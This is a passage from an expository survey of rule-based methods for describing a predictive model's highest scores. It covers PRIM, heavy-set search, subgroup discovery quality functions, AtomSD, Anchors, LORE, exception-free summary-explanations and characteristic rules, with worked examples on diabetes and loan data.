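Malioutov and colleagues tested the shortcut on artificial data with 1,500 cases, in which they had raised the weights in a region defined by three features. Its totals were on average 8% below those of the exact method. They also fitted regression trees to the weights and took the heaviest leaf, which fell 21% short. They attribute this shortfall to the fact that regression trees are fitted to predict every weight accurately rather than to find one heavy group. Yao and colleagues' longer candidate rules also come from tree leaves, although combining rules from many trees may make up for some of the loss.

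The same data show that maximising an average can select a small region where random noise happens to be high. The raised region contained 163 cases. When its true mean was 0.2, the rule with the largest average covered only 75 cases, the minimum allowed, and their mean weight was 0.52. Most of the excess over 0.2 came from noise. Maximising the total gave a rule covering 139 cases with a mean of 0.38, which is still too high but closer to the true value.

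An ordinary significance test doesn't detect this because it assumes that the analyst chose the group before looking at the data. Malioutov and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the weights among the cases and search again to see how extreme the best rule looks when there is nothing to find. They compared a random forest with a logistic regression on electricity data and found a rule where the forest's predictions exceeded the other model's by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.31 across all cases. The t-statistic, which measures the size of a difference relative to the noise, was 32.7. It fell to 9.9 after they allowed for similar cases having similar weights. With shuffled weights, the best rules mostly had t-statistics between 3 and 6, although analysts often treat values above 2 as significant. The rule passed the test, but a rule with a t-statistic of 4 would not have. An analyst could test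 a rule's ABBR in the same way by shuffling the ranks.

The shortcut produced readable rules on real data. In a census dataset of 1.7 million people, it found a group of roughly 10% in which 84% earned at least $50,000, compared with 39% of everyone. The rule selected people aged 30 or over who had at least a bachelor's degree and worked at least 40 hours a week. The weights were based on people's actual incomes relative to the $50,000 limit, not on a model's scores.

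### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they guarantee and in how much data they can handle:

| Method | Guarantee | Numerical features | Separate peaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM | None | Moves limits in thin slices | One box per run | Low, since each peel compares two slices per feature |
| AMORE | Best rule only if features are independent | Grows intervals from bins | Tries several peaks, reports the best rule | No timings published |
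| Heavy sets, exact | Best rule for the given cut-offs | Needs a list of possible cut-offs | One rule per run | Up to 30 minutes for 1,500 cases |
| Heavy sets, shortcut | Best limits for one feature at a time | Considers every value | One rule per run | 18 seconds for a million cases and 100 features |

The exact method's guarantee helps in judging the other methods. If an analyst takes a sample of 1,500 cases and finds that the best possible rule has an ABBR of 0.88 at a support of 0.1, a search that reaches 0.87 on the same sample can gain at most 0.01 at that support unless it uses a longer rule or a list of rules. The same check would show how much of the gap to the ceiling in Yao and colleagues' experiments comes from the search. But the guarantee applies only to the cases in the sample, and part of the best rule's ABBR there may be due to chance.

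For large datasets, the options are PRIM, AMORE and the shortcut, and there is little evidence to guide the choice. Chen and colleagues and Malioutov and colleagues each compared their method with decision or regression trees, but not with PRIM. An advantage of PRIM is that it produces a series of boxes, so the user can see how the mean rank changes with the support before choosing one.

One box is often not enough to describe all the high-scoring cases. *Cross-validation and Peeling Strategies* (2015) notes that the regions with a high output may be disjoint, and a single rule can then describe only one of them or include the lower-scoring cases in between. In the earlier example, any box that holds both the old, inactive patients and the severely obese 40-year-olds also holds many people who belong to neither group. An analyst can repeat the search, each time without the cases already covered,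 or add the boxes to the candidate pool of Rule List Search, which then chooses the combination.

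## Subgroup discovery with the model's score as the target

PRIM, AMORE and the search for heavy sets each report one rule per run, whereas subgroup discovery usually returns the k best rules. The analyst chooses a target property and searches for groups that a short rule can describe and whose target values differ from those of the whole population. The analyst also chooses the formula that scores each group, called the quality function. Subgroup discovery took shape in the 1990s, and *Subgroup Discovery* (Atzmueller, 2015) reviews the field.

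In subgroup discovery, the target is usually a recorded outcome, such as whether each patient developed diabetes. If the analyst replaces the outcomes with a model's scores, the same search becomes a post-hoc explanation of the model. Suppose night-shift workers often develop diabetes, but the model gives them average scores. A search on outcomes would find this group, but a search on scores would not. A search on scores can also include patients whose outcomes are not yet known, because the model can still score them.

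### How an exponent chooses the size of the group

Atzmueller gives a family of quality functions for numerical targets:

q = n^a × (m − m₀)

Here n is the number of cases the rule covers, m is their mean target value, m₀ is the mean for the whole population, and a is an exponent between 0 and 1. The exponent sets how much weight size gets. In this invented example, 1,000 patients have a mean score of 0.30, and three rules cover groups of different sizes:

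| Patients covered | Mean score | Shift in mean | q with a = 0 | q with a = 0.5 | q with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 2.7 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **4.0** | 40 |
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.2 | **50** |

The smallest group ranks first if the exponent a is below about 0.25, and the largest ranks first if a is above about 0.86. To rank equally with another group, a group with half the shift must be twice as large when a = 1 and four times as large when a = 0.5.

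With a = 0, group size doesn't count, so the analyst usually needs to set a minimum size, as Atzmueller notes. With a = 0.5, the function ranks groups in the same order as a z-score. The mean of a random group typically differs from the population mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so multiplying the shift by √n measures how surprising that shift would be in a random group. With a = 1, if each case's weight is its score minus the population mean, the function equals the group's total weight, which is what a search for heavy sets maximises.

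None of these reasons accounts for how many patients a hospital can treat. If it can take 100, the analyst should compare only groups of 100. The factor n^a is then the same for every group, so the exponent doesn't affect their order. If the target is rank divided by N, the groups are ordered by ABBR.

A mean can also hide a mixed group. A hundred patients who all score about 0.70 have the same mean as fifty who score 0.95 and fifty who score 0.45. *Identifying Consistent Statements about Numerical Data with Dispersion-Corrected Subgroup Discovery* (2017) proposes replacing a group's size with

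support × (1 − spread in the group / spread in the population)

where spread is the average distance from the median, and a negative result counts as zero. If the population's spread is 0.20, a group with a support of 0.1 and a spread of 0.05 gets 0.075, while an equally large group with a spread of 0.15 gets 0.025. This measure is useful when someone will treat every member of the group alike.

### Skipping groups that cannot win

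*Optimistic estimate pruning strategies for fast exhaustive subgroup discovery* (2008) points out that quality functions aren't monotonic. Like ABBR, they can rise when a rule gets longer, so a search can't prune by quality the way Apriori prunes by support.

The search can use an optimistic estimate, an upper bound on the quality of every rule that adds conditions to the current one. If this bound is below the quality of the worst rule in the current top k, the search can safely skip all those longer rules.

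For example, the ten diabetes patients have a mean score of 0.457. With a = 1, a rule's quality is the sum of the covered patients' scores after subtracting 0.457 from each. Suppose the analyst wants only the best rule, and the best found so far is "BMI above 31", which covers the patients ranked 7 to 10 and has a quality of 1.37.

The search now considers the rule "high blood pressure", which covers the patients ranked 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10 and has a quality of 1.07. Adding conditions could at best exclude the patient at rank 5, the only one of the five who scores below the mean, which would raise the quality to 1.14. Since this is less than 1.37, the search skips every longer rule that contains "high blood pressure", even though the condition covers half the patients.

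The rule "age at least 44" has a lower quality, only 0.81. But it covers all five patients who score above the mean, so its optimistic estimate is 1.43 and the search has to continue. Adding "BMI at least 27" removes exactly the two patients who score below the mean and raises the quality to 1.43. A search that dropped the rules with the lowest quality might have missed the combined rule.

For other exponents, Lemmerich and colleagues sort the covered cases by target value, calculate the quality of the top case, the top two, the top three and so on, and take the highest result. Atzmueller calls an estimate tight if some subset of the cases reaches it, even if no rule describes that subset. In tests on 24 datasets, Lemmerich and colleagues' algorithms consistently cut running times by more than a factor of ten.

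The search finds the best rule only among the conditions it receives. Lemmerich and colleagues assume someone has already chosen the cut-offs. If the list contains "BMI above 30" and "BMI above 35" but the model's scores jump at 32, even an exhaustive search can't find the best cut-off.

The k best rules may also be near-copies of one another. For instance, "BMI above 35 and age above 20" might cover almost the same patients as "BMI above 35". To address this, Atzmueller describes comparing each rule with its shorter versions and dropping the longer rule if a shorter one has a higher mean.

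### A measure of difference without direction

Other quality functions compare the whole distribution of target values instead of the mean. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With scores sorted into ranges, it is

KL = sum over all ranges of p × ln(p / p₀)

where p is the share of the group with scores in a range and p₀ is the share of the population. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the group contains more of what is rare in the population. The support-weighted version multiplies it by the group's support s, giving s × KL.

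KL divergence measures how different a group is, but not in which direction. Here is another invented population of 1,000 patients, with three possible groups of 100:

| Group | Low scores | Middling scores | High scores | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Mostly high | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.90 |
| All middling | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.20 |
| All high | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

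The group with only high scores has the largest divergence, but there may be no short rule that describes it. Of the other two groups, a search by KL divergence returns the patients with middling scores, although the mostly high group has six times the population's share of high scores. Weighting by support does not change this, because the groups are the same size.

Replacing scores with ranks makes this worse. Any group that fills an unbroken tenth of the ranking has a divergence of ln 10 (about 2.30), the highest possible at that support. The top tenth and the exact middle tenth therefore tie, although their ABBRs are 0.95 and 0.50.

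This can help an auditor who wants to find any unusual behaviour. If a group of patients all score close to 0.5, the model might lack the information to tell them apart. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) uses a divergence to find groups in which two populations differ. In one example, a group of people aged 45 to 70 have incomes similar to everyone else's, but the incomes of men and women within the group clearly differ. A search based on mean income alone would have missed this group. To explain extreme scores, though, an analyst needs a measure with a direction, such as the shift in the mean score or rank.

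### Fixing the size and building groups from atoms

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, argue against combining size and divergence in one number. They object that every such formula commits the user to one trade-off, as the exponent does. They also argue that weighting by support doesn't properly correct for small samples. A random sample never matches the population exactly, so its estimated divergence tends to be above zero even if the true value is zero. Multiplying by support can then rank a large ordinary group above a small unusual one.

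A simulation shows that estimation error can rank an ordinary group above an unusual one. The unusual group has a support of 0.08 and a true divergence of about 0.25, so its correct weighted value (support times divergence) is 0.02. The ordinary group has a support of 0.15 and a true divergence of zero, but an estimated divergence of just 0.13 would raise its weighted value to about 0.02. With 30 cases from the unusual group and 57 from the ordinary one, the ordinary group ranked higher in more than 20% of 300 trials. This is less of a concern for an analyst who can score 30,000 cases, since a group with a support of 0.1 would then contain 3,000.

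Yang and colleagues instead look for the group with the highest divergence among those with at least a given support. Their answer uses atoms, regions where the target has the same distribution throughout. If an atom contains 80% high scores, so does every part of it. They assume that atoms make up the whole feature space and that each atom has parts of every size up to its own. Under these assumptions, they prove that for every minimum support there is an optimal group made up of whole atoms and at most one partial atom.

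The proof considers a group that contains parts of two atoms. Suppose 20% of all patients have high scores. Atom A contains 100 patients, 80% with high scores, and atom B contains 100 patients, 50% with high scores. The group contains half of each, so 65% of its members have high scores, and its divergence is 0.48. Replacing its patients from B with the rest of A raises the divergence to 0.83, while the opposite swap lowers it to 0.22. The average of the two is 0.53, which is higher than the original group's 0.48.

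This is always the case because KL divergence is convex. As cases move from one atom to the other, the curve lies below the straight line between its ends, so at least one end is better than the mixture. At each end, an atom is either full or empty. If the two atoms have the same distribution, the swap changes nothing, so the analyst can still make it. Repeating the swap leaves at most one partial atom, which may be necessary to reach the required size. For example, a group of 150 patients could contain all of A and half of B.

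An analyst thus has to choose among a limited number of atoms instead of every possible region. But the choice can still be difficult. Yang and colleagues prove that finding the best combination of whole atoms is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Their algorithm, AtomSD, uses a greedy search:

1. Fit a tree that estimates the distribution of the target in each leaf, and treat the leaves as atoms.
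2. Start with all the atoms. Remove or add one at a time, always making the change that raises the divergence most while keeping the group large enough, until no change helps.
3. Try each atom as the partial one. Tighten one limit on one feature at a time, as long as this raises the divergence, and keep the best result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither brings an improvement.

Like PRIM, AtomSD starts with all cases and removes some, but it removes whole leaves and can put them back. Its result can also consist of several separate regions, which a single box can't describe.

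### How AtomSD performed

Yang and colleagues compared AtomSD with four other methods on 19 datasets, with minimum group sizes of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 300 cases. AtomSD found the group with the highest divergence on held-out data in 78 of the 95 comparisons. Its average rank among the five methods was 1.25.

Part of this lead comes from how the comparison was set up. The other methods ran with their default settings, and a method scored zero if it returned no group of the required size. With a minimum of 300 cases, RSD, one of these methods, scored zero on all 19 datasets. Yang and colleagues reply that users shouldn't have to retune a method for every size they want. That is reasonable, but the comparison still partly measures whether a method lets the user set a minimum size.

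Two of their additional experiments had more modest results. When the only requirement was a minimum of 50 cases, and AtomSD could return only a single leaf, it came first on 10 of the 19 datasets, with an average rank of 1.79 compared with 2.39 for RSD. When the minimum support was 0.1, a typical size for a tail, AtomSD came first on 14 datasets, with an average rank of 1.47. The next best method had an average rank of 2.79, and the gap of 1.32 is slightly below the 1.40 needed for statistical significance in their test.

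All of these tests used recorded targets, not model scores, and the theory fits some models better than others. If the black box is a single decision tree, its leaves are exact atoms, because every case in a leaf gets the same score. A forest of 500 trees divides the cases much more finely, so very few may share an atom. A neural network's score can change smoothly with every feature, and then no region of useful size has a constant distribution. For forests and neural networks, the leaves of AtomSD's tree would only approximate atoms, and nobody has yet measured how good the resulting groups are.

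The atoms can also improve a group that another method has found. Yang and colleagues ran the greedy search on only the atoms that overlapped each such group. This raised the divergence in most cases for all four methods.

### Taking atoms from the top

Choosing atoms is much easier if the aim is a high mean rank. The mean rank of several disjoint atoms is the average of their mean ranks, weighted by size. Replacing cases from a low-ranked atom with unused cases from a higher-ranked one therefore raises the group's mean. To build the best group of a given size, we add atoms from the highest mean rank down and split the last one if necessary. This greedy method is exact because the mean changes linearly as cases move between atoms, whereas KL divergence changes nonlinearly.

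For example, suppose these are the four highest-ranked atoms of a model and the target support is 0.10:

| Atom | Support | Mean rank / N | Cumulative support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The best group contains A, B and half of C. Its ABBR is (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.93 + 0.03 × 0.88) / 0.10, or 0.927. Yao and colleagues' interpolation uses the same calculation, but their rules can overlap, unlike atoms.

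If the analyst can't split atoms, taking them from the top may not be best. A and C together have a support of exactly 0.10 and an ABBR of 0.912. A, B and C together have a support of 0.13 and an ABBR of 0.916, so the larger group is better if 0.10 is the minimum support but not allowed if 0.10 is the maximum. With many atoms of different sizes, finding the best combination under a strict maximum is a version of the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard.

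A bigger problem is that this method doesn't control the number of rules. If every atom is a leaf with 2% of the cases, the top tenth takes five rules, but with leaves of 0.5% it takes twenty. Splitting a leaf never lowers the best possible ABBR, because the analyst can put the two halves back together. In the extreme case, where every patient is a separate atom, the group reaches the ceiling of 0.95 with one rule per patient. The analyst therefore needs to limit the number of rules, as in Rule List Search, or the size of the tree.

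When rules are made from atoms, each covered patient satisfies exactly one of them, so it's clear which rule applies. But these rules often need extra conditions to keep them from overlapping. Among the ten patients, "BMI above 30" and "age above 60" overlap, so a tree might change the second rule to "age above 60 and BMI of 30 or less". The added condition makes it look as if a low BMI contributed to a high score.

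### Explaining recommendations

In *Methods for explaining Top-N recommendations through subgroup discovery*, Iferroudjene, Lonjarret and colleagues (2023) apply subgroup discovery to model scores to explain why a recommender system suggests certain items, such as five video games, based on a user's past purchases. They search for subgroups among altered versions of that one user's history.

They create these versions by removing items in every possible combination and run the recommender on each version. The target is a single number that combines the recommender's scores for the originally recommended items. Subgroup discovery then finds the set of past items whose presence is associated with the highest target values. The quality function is the one above with a = 0.5.

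Their small example has a user with three past items, numbered 5, 12 and 580:

| Items left in the history | Combined score |
|---|---|
| 5, 12 and 580 | 0.91 |
| 5 and 12 | 0.98 |
| 5 and 580 | 0.88 |
| 12 and 580 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.25 |
| 580 | 0.24 |

The mean of the seven scores is 0.60. Four histories contain item 5, and their mean is 0.90, so the quality of this group is √4 × 0.30, or 0.60. Two histories contain both 5 and 12. Their mean is higher, at 0.945, but their quality is only 0.48. The explanation is therefore item 5 alone. With a = 0, it would have been the pair. (The paper prints a quality of 4.12 for item 5, which doesn't follow from its formula, but the order of the explanations is the same.)

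Every combination of items occurs once in this design, so item 5 can't get a high quality just because people who buy it also tend to buy something else, as it could in a search of existing cases. But the number of versions doubles with each item. A history of 15 items has 32,767 versions, which is why Iferroudjene and colleagues include only users with 2 to 15 items. They also use a second method that changes the order of the items, because some recommenders depend on which purchase came last.

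They tested the explanations on two recommenders and four datasets, with a sample of 1,400 users for each dataset. With the way of combining scores that they found most promising, an explanation contained about 37% of a user's items on average. Removing those items changed 37% of the top five recommendations, or slightly fewer than two. Keeping only those items preserved about 60% of the top five. These figures are hard to judge because the results don't include a comparison with removing the same number of random items.

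Iferroudjene and colleagues also combined the explanations for many users into a set of rules and used it as a recommender. It performed about as well as the original models, and sometimes better. They conclude that the rules can mimic the models, but they measured performance against what users chose, and two recommenders can be equally accurate while suggesting different items.

### Grouping predictions that share an explanation

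*Interpretable Summaries of Black Box Incident Triaging with Subgroup Discovery* (2021) instead uses subgroups to find incident reports that can share one explanation, because nobody can read thousands of separate ones. The black box is a neural network for triaging these reports, trained on about 170,000 of them. Each explanation takes a common form, a simple linear model that imitates the network for similar reports, with weights on the words they contain.

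It fits one linear model to each group and its surrounding cases. The search tries to minimize the quality measure, which is the sum of squared differences between this model's outputs and the network's. Fewer groups leave less to read, but each shared model has to fit a more varied set of reports.

These groups don't describe the highest scores, since one linear model may fit both high-scoring and low-scoring reports. An analyst could first select the top-scoring tenth and then group those cases by their local explanations. For the diabetes model, this might separate patients who score high mainly because of their weight from patients of similar weight whose scores depend more on blood pressure.

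## Rules that start from individual predictions

One way to describe a tail of the score distribution from single predictions is to group top-scoring cases by their local explanations. A more direct way is to write a rule for each extreme case and then merge the rules. This can work because a rule for one case usually covers others too.

Most methods of this kind explain yes/no predictions. To use them on the highest scores, an analyst can label the top tenth of cases as yes and the rest as no.

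### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a rule that holds a prediction in place. The rule must apply to the case, and the prediction must nearly always stay the same when everything outside the rule changes at random:

Pr(altered case gets the original prediction | altered case satisfies the rule) ≥ 0.95

For tabular data, an altered case keeps the values that the rule mentions and fills the rest of the row with values sampled from a dataset.

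Anchors tests whether a rule's conditions are enough to produce the prediction, which ABBR does not measure. In the diabetes model that relies on past prescriptions, the rule "BMI above 30 and high blood pressure" covers high-scoring patients only because patients who meet it tend to have the prescriptions. The rule has a high ABBR but fails as an anchor, because most of the altered cases score low once their prescriptions come from random patients. The method's disadvantage is that mixing rows can create implausible patients, and the model's predictions for them also count towards the result.

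The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. Estimating a candidate's precision takes many altered cases, each of which the model has to score. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a bandit problem, in which the aim is to find the best of several options with as few samples as possible. At each step, the algorithm draws one altered case for the candidate with the highest estimated precision and one for the other candidate that could still plausibly be better. It stops sampling when the second candidate's precision could be higher by at most 0.1. The search keeps ten candidates at each length and returns the qualifying rule that applies to the most cases.

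On three datasets with three types of model, anchors predicted the model's output correctly for 93% to nearly 100% of the held-out cases they covered. Their average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6% of cases. Some anchors are very short. For example, a credit score of 649 or less was enough for one model to predict a bad loan.

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that rare classes and borderline predictions may need very specific anchors. For a man whose predicted probability of earning over $50,000 was 0.57, the anchor had nine conditions. A tail is a rare class by definition. If it contains a tenth of the cases, a rule with no conditions has a precision of about 10% for a case inside the tail and 90% for a case outside it. To reach 95%, an anchor must raise the precision by 85 percentage points for a case inside the tail, but by only five for a case outside it. Anchors for extreme cases will therefore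 probably be longer.

### LORE

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, deal with rare classes by generating equal numbers of neighbours with each prediction. Their method, LORE, has three steps:

1. Generate two sets of artificial cases close to the case in question, one with the same prediction and one with the opposite prediction.
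2. Fit a decision tree to the two sets combined.
3. Read off the path that the case follows as a rule, and the nearest paths to the opposite prediction as counterfactual rules.

The first step uses a genetic algorithm that starts with copies of the case. In each of ten generations, it swaps values between cases, replaces some values at random and keeps the best results. For the set with the same prediction as the original, each artificial case gets one point for having that prediction, plus 1 minus its distance from the original, minus one point if it is an exact copy. A case at a distance of 0.2 gets 1.8 points if it has the same prediction and 0.8 if it doesn't, while an exact copy gets 1.

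In one of their examples, a bank refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The path in the tree gives the rule "age at most 25, clerk, and income at most 900". Four other paths lead to approval:

| Path to approval | Conditions the applicant fails |
|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | 1 |
| Age above 17 and at most 25, other job | 1 |
| Age above 25, other job, income at most 1,500 | 2 |
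| Age above 25, income above 1,500 | 2 |

LORE keeps the first two, so under the counterfactual rules, an income above 900 or a different type of job would have changed the applicant's decision. With the top tenth as the yes class, the same output would show what puts a patient in that tenth and which small changes would take them out of it.

LORE's local trees were small, with an average depth of about five on two datasets, one on reoffending and one on German borrowers. They matched the black box's prediction for the case being explained 94.2% of the time on the reoffending data and 92.5% on the German data, compared with 90.2% and 88.0% for a single tree built for all the test cases. For about one German borrower in 13, LORE's rule therefore explained a decision that the black box had not made.

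### Rules without exceptions

In *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023) require a rule to have no exceptions in the data. An example would be "all 500 people with a credit history of less than five years were predicted to default". They worry that customers will contradict looser explanations. If a bank tells someone that their credit history is too short, that person may know someone with a shorter history who got a loan.

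In a working paper, Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019) describe a method for explaining an individual prediction with a short rule. The rule must apply to the case being explained, and everyone in the dataset who satisfies it must get the same prediction. They call the rule a "summary-explanation" because it is true whether or not the model uses the features it mentions.

The ten diabetes patients show how the search works. Suppose the analyst wants to explain the prediction for the patient ranked 10, with a threshold of 0.5. Patients ranked 6 to 10 then get a yes, and those ranked 1 to 5 get a no. The rule may use any of four conditions that the patient meets, and each condition excludes some of the patients with a no:

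| Condition | Ranks of the patients with a no that it excludes |
|---|---|
| Age above 60 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| BMI above 30 | 1, 2, 4 |
| High blood pressure | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Exercise below 20 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |

A rule has no exceptions if its conditions together exclude all five patients with a no. Finding the shortest such rule is a minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard but can often be solved in practice. The integer program has one yes/no variable per condition, indicating whether the rule includes it. For each patient with a no, a constraint requires the rule to include at least one condition that the patient fails. In this example, the shortest rule is "age above 60".

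To find the rule with the largest support, Rudin and Shaposhnik add a variable for each patient with a yes. The program can count that patient as covered only if the patient meets all the chosen conditions. It maximises the number of covered patients, subject to a limit on the number of conditions.

Three rules tie for the largest support, each covering three of the ten patients. "Age above 60" covers ranks 6, 9 and 10, as does "high blood pressure and exercise below 20". "BMI above 30 and exercise below 20" covers ranks 8, 9 and 10, which are the upper 30% tail. Its ABBR is 0.90, compared with 0.83 for the other two, but the three rules remain tied at a threshold of 0.5. If the analyst instead counts only the top three patients as a yes, the patient ranked 6 becomes an exception to the other two rules, and the search returns the BMI rule.

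More generally, suppose that a share p of all cases get a yes. An exception-free rule with support s covers only cases from that share, so its ABBR must lie between

1 − p + s/2 and 1 − s/2

For a rule with a support of 0.04, this range is 0.52 to 0.98 if half of all cases get a yes, but 0.92 to 0.98 if only the top tenth do. Moving the threshold to the edge of the tail therefore removes most of the disadvantage of using yes/no predictions.

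For numerical features, the search first sets each cut-off at the patient's own value. A tighter cut-off can never add an exception, so this can't make the shortest rule longer. The search then loosens the cut-offs to gain support. For the patient ranked 10, it starts with "age at least 68", which covers one person, and lowers the limit to 66 and then 63. The next value, 58, belongs to a patient with a no, so the search stops at 63, with three people covered.

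### How large exception-free rules are

Rudin and Shaposhnik tested their method on several types of model, using FICO loan data on 9,871 applicants. With numerical cut-offs, each rule had 2.14 conditions and covered 1,020 applicants on average, and took less than 30 seconds to find. With hand-prepared yes/no features, each rule covered 778 applicants on average, and allowing one more condition raised that average by roughly 300.

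Coverage varied widely around these averages, and about a tenth of the rules with numerical cut-offs covered 29 applicants or fewer. Having no exceptions among 29 people is weak evidence about new applicants, because a group of that size would still contain none about 5% of the time if the true exception rate were 10%. For a group of 1,020, a true rate of 0.3% would give the same 5% chance. Both the 10% and 0.3% rates are optimistic because the search picks rules for having no exceptions in the data.

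An exception-free rule may also cover few cases because one unusual case prevents a broader one. *Explaining with Greater Support* (Peng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) proposes q-consistent rules, which cover more cases by allowing a limited share of exceptions. Among the ten patients, "high blood pressure" has one exception at a threshold of 0.5, the patient ranked 5. If the analyst accepts a consistency of 80%, this single condition is enough for a rule, and the support rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The drawback for describing the tail is that the ABBR falls to 0.74.

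### Exceptions that are not in the data

A rule may have no exceptions in a dataset simply because the dataset is small. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, give the example of Alice, who has ten open accounts and is refused a loan. If the bank's records include only a few customers with ten accounts, and it refused them all, then "ten open accounts" is a rule without exceptions. But the model might approve someone with ten accounts and a higher income. Geng and colleagues call Rudin and Shaposhnik's requirement "data consistency", and reserve "global consistency" for rules that hold for every possible combination of values.

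Checking every combination is impossible for most models. With 34 features and a rule that fixes ten of them, the analyst would have to try every combination of values for the other 24. Geng and colleagues instead use existing software to find counterfactuals, which here are small changes that turn a bad outcome into a good one. If the changed case still satisfies the rule's conditions, it is an exception, and the rule needs another condition to exclude it.

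They illustrate this with a customer who is 50 and has four accounts, an income of 500 and a debt of 10,000. The bank refuses the customer a loan, and the first candidate rule is "age at most 50 and at least four accounts". The software finds two exceptions:

| Change that leads to approval | Conditions that would exclude it |
|---|---|
| Five accounts and an income of 900 | At most four accounts, or income at most 500 |
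| Income of 600 and a debt of 2,000 | Income at most 500, or debt of at least 10,000 |

Adding "income at most 500" excludes both. The algorithm then looks for exceptions to the longer rule and repeats the process until it finds none. In effect, it solves the same set cover problem as Rudin and Shaposhnik but generates the exceptions as it goes.

By this stricter standard, 97.4% of the rules from Rudin and Shaposhnik's method on the income data had exceptions, as did about 87.0% of the rules from Anchors. Geng and colleagues report that their own two counterfactual-based algorithms produced only globally consistent rules. However, they used the same counterfactual software to build their rules and to check everyone's, and failing to find an exception doesn't prove that there isn't one. Anchors aims for 95% precision, so some exceptions are expected. Some of the exceptions may also be combinations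 of values that no real person has, which matter little to an analyst who wants to describe actual high-scoring cases.

The method is well suited to explaining a model's lowest scores when a low score means refusal. It shows a low-scoring applicant which features guarantee a low score, provided the search hasn't missed an exception.

### Building a list from exception-free rules

Exception-free rules were the "other candidates" in the earlier comparison on six datasets. Yao and colleagues built one around every case that scored above a threshold, then gave them all to Rule List Search to combine. With confidence intervals added, the results at a threshold of 0.5 are:

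| Predicted outcome | ABBR with usual candidates | ABBR with exception-free candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.941 ± 0.031 | 0.697 ± 0.062 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.935 ± 0.014 | 0.903 ± 0.011 |
| Diabetes | 0.933 ± 0.010 | 0.912 ± 0.007 |
| Loan default (FICO) | 0.913 ± 0.020 | 0.862 ± 0.018 |
| Reoffending | 0.910 ± 0.008 | 0.886 ± 0.012 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.880 ± 0.003 | 0.861 ± 0.008 |

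The intervals don't overlap on any dataset, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Outside the income data, though, they are fairly small, between 0.019 and 0.051.

The threshold alone may not explain why the income result is so low. The candidates needed a support of at least 0.1, so by the formula above, their ABBR on the data they came from had to be at least 1.05 − p. A value of 0.697 is possible only if the model predicts an income above $50,000 for at least 35% of people. If the real share is lower, something else must have reduced the average. Perhaps few or no rules reached the minimum support in some runs, so the dummy rule, with an ABBR of 0.5, filled much of the list. The unusually wide interval would fit this, but Yao and colleagues don't report how many rules each run produced.

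The minimum support was probably a serious obstacle on the FICO data too. It required each rule to cover a tenth of the 10,459 cases, or about 1,046, which is slightly more than the average rule covered in Rudin and Shaposhnik's own experiment.

Yao and colleagues got no results at a threshold of 0.9 and give two reasons. They say that perfectly consistent rules are nearly impossible to find at such a high threshold, and that the integer program becomes intractable when rules may use many features. The first reason can't be quite right as stated. A model gives identical cases the same score, so a rule that specifies all of a case's values is always perfectly consistent. Perfectly consistent rules therefore exist at any threshold, but they may all fall short of the minimum support. This must happen if fewer than a tenth of the cases score above 0.9.

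A fairer test would count the top tenth of the ranking as a yes and lower the minimum support to 0.02, as in Rule List Search. Every exception-free rule would then have an ABBR of at least 0.91 on the data it came from. The comparison would show whether these rules are worse at describing the tail or whether the settings caused their weaker results.

### Merging local rules

Rule List Search merges the rules by ABBR. Ribeiro and colleagues instead merge anchors by coverage, starting with the anchor that covers the most cases and then repeatedly adding the one that covers the most remaining cases. For one model of reoffending, a random anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten anchors picked this way covered about half. To describe a tail, an analyst should count only the tail cases that each anchor adds, because otherwise the procedure will favour broad rules for ordinary cases.

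Merging anchors into one list can raise the error rate. Suppose two anchors each cover 100 cases, 95 of them in the tail, and they share 80 tail cases but no exceptions. The merged list covers 110 tail cases and 10 exceptions, so precision drops from 95% to 92%. The drop is larger when more anchors share the same tail cases but have separate exceptions. Exception-free rules don't have this problem on the data they came from, because a merged list of them has no exceptions either.

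### Characteristic rules

All the rules so far run from features to the prediction: if a patient has heart disease and a high BMI, the score is high. A characteristic rule runs the other way and describes what high-scoring patients have in common. Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis (2024), in *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules*, call the usual kind discriminative and measure the two with different probabilities:

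- Confidence of a discriminative rule = Pr(class | conditions)
- Confidence of a characteristic rule = Pr(conditions | class)

If the class is the tail, the first is tail precision and the second is tail recall. They can differ greatly, as in this invented set of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are in the upper tail:

| Conditions | Patients who meet them | Number in the tail | Tail precision | Tail recall |
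|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease and BMI above 35 | 30 | 27 | 90% | 27% |
| High blood pressure | 450 | 90 | 20% | 90% |
| Saw a doctor this year | 900 | 96 | 11% | 96% |

Only one in five patients with high blood pressure has a score in the top tenth, but nine in ten patients with scores in the top tenth have high blood pressure. The condition in the first row is a reliable sign of a high score, but most patients in the top tenth don't meet it.

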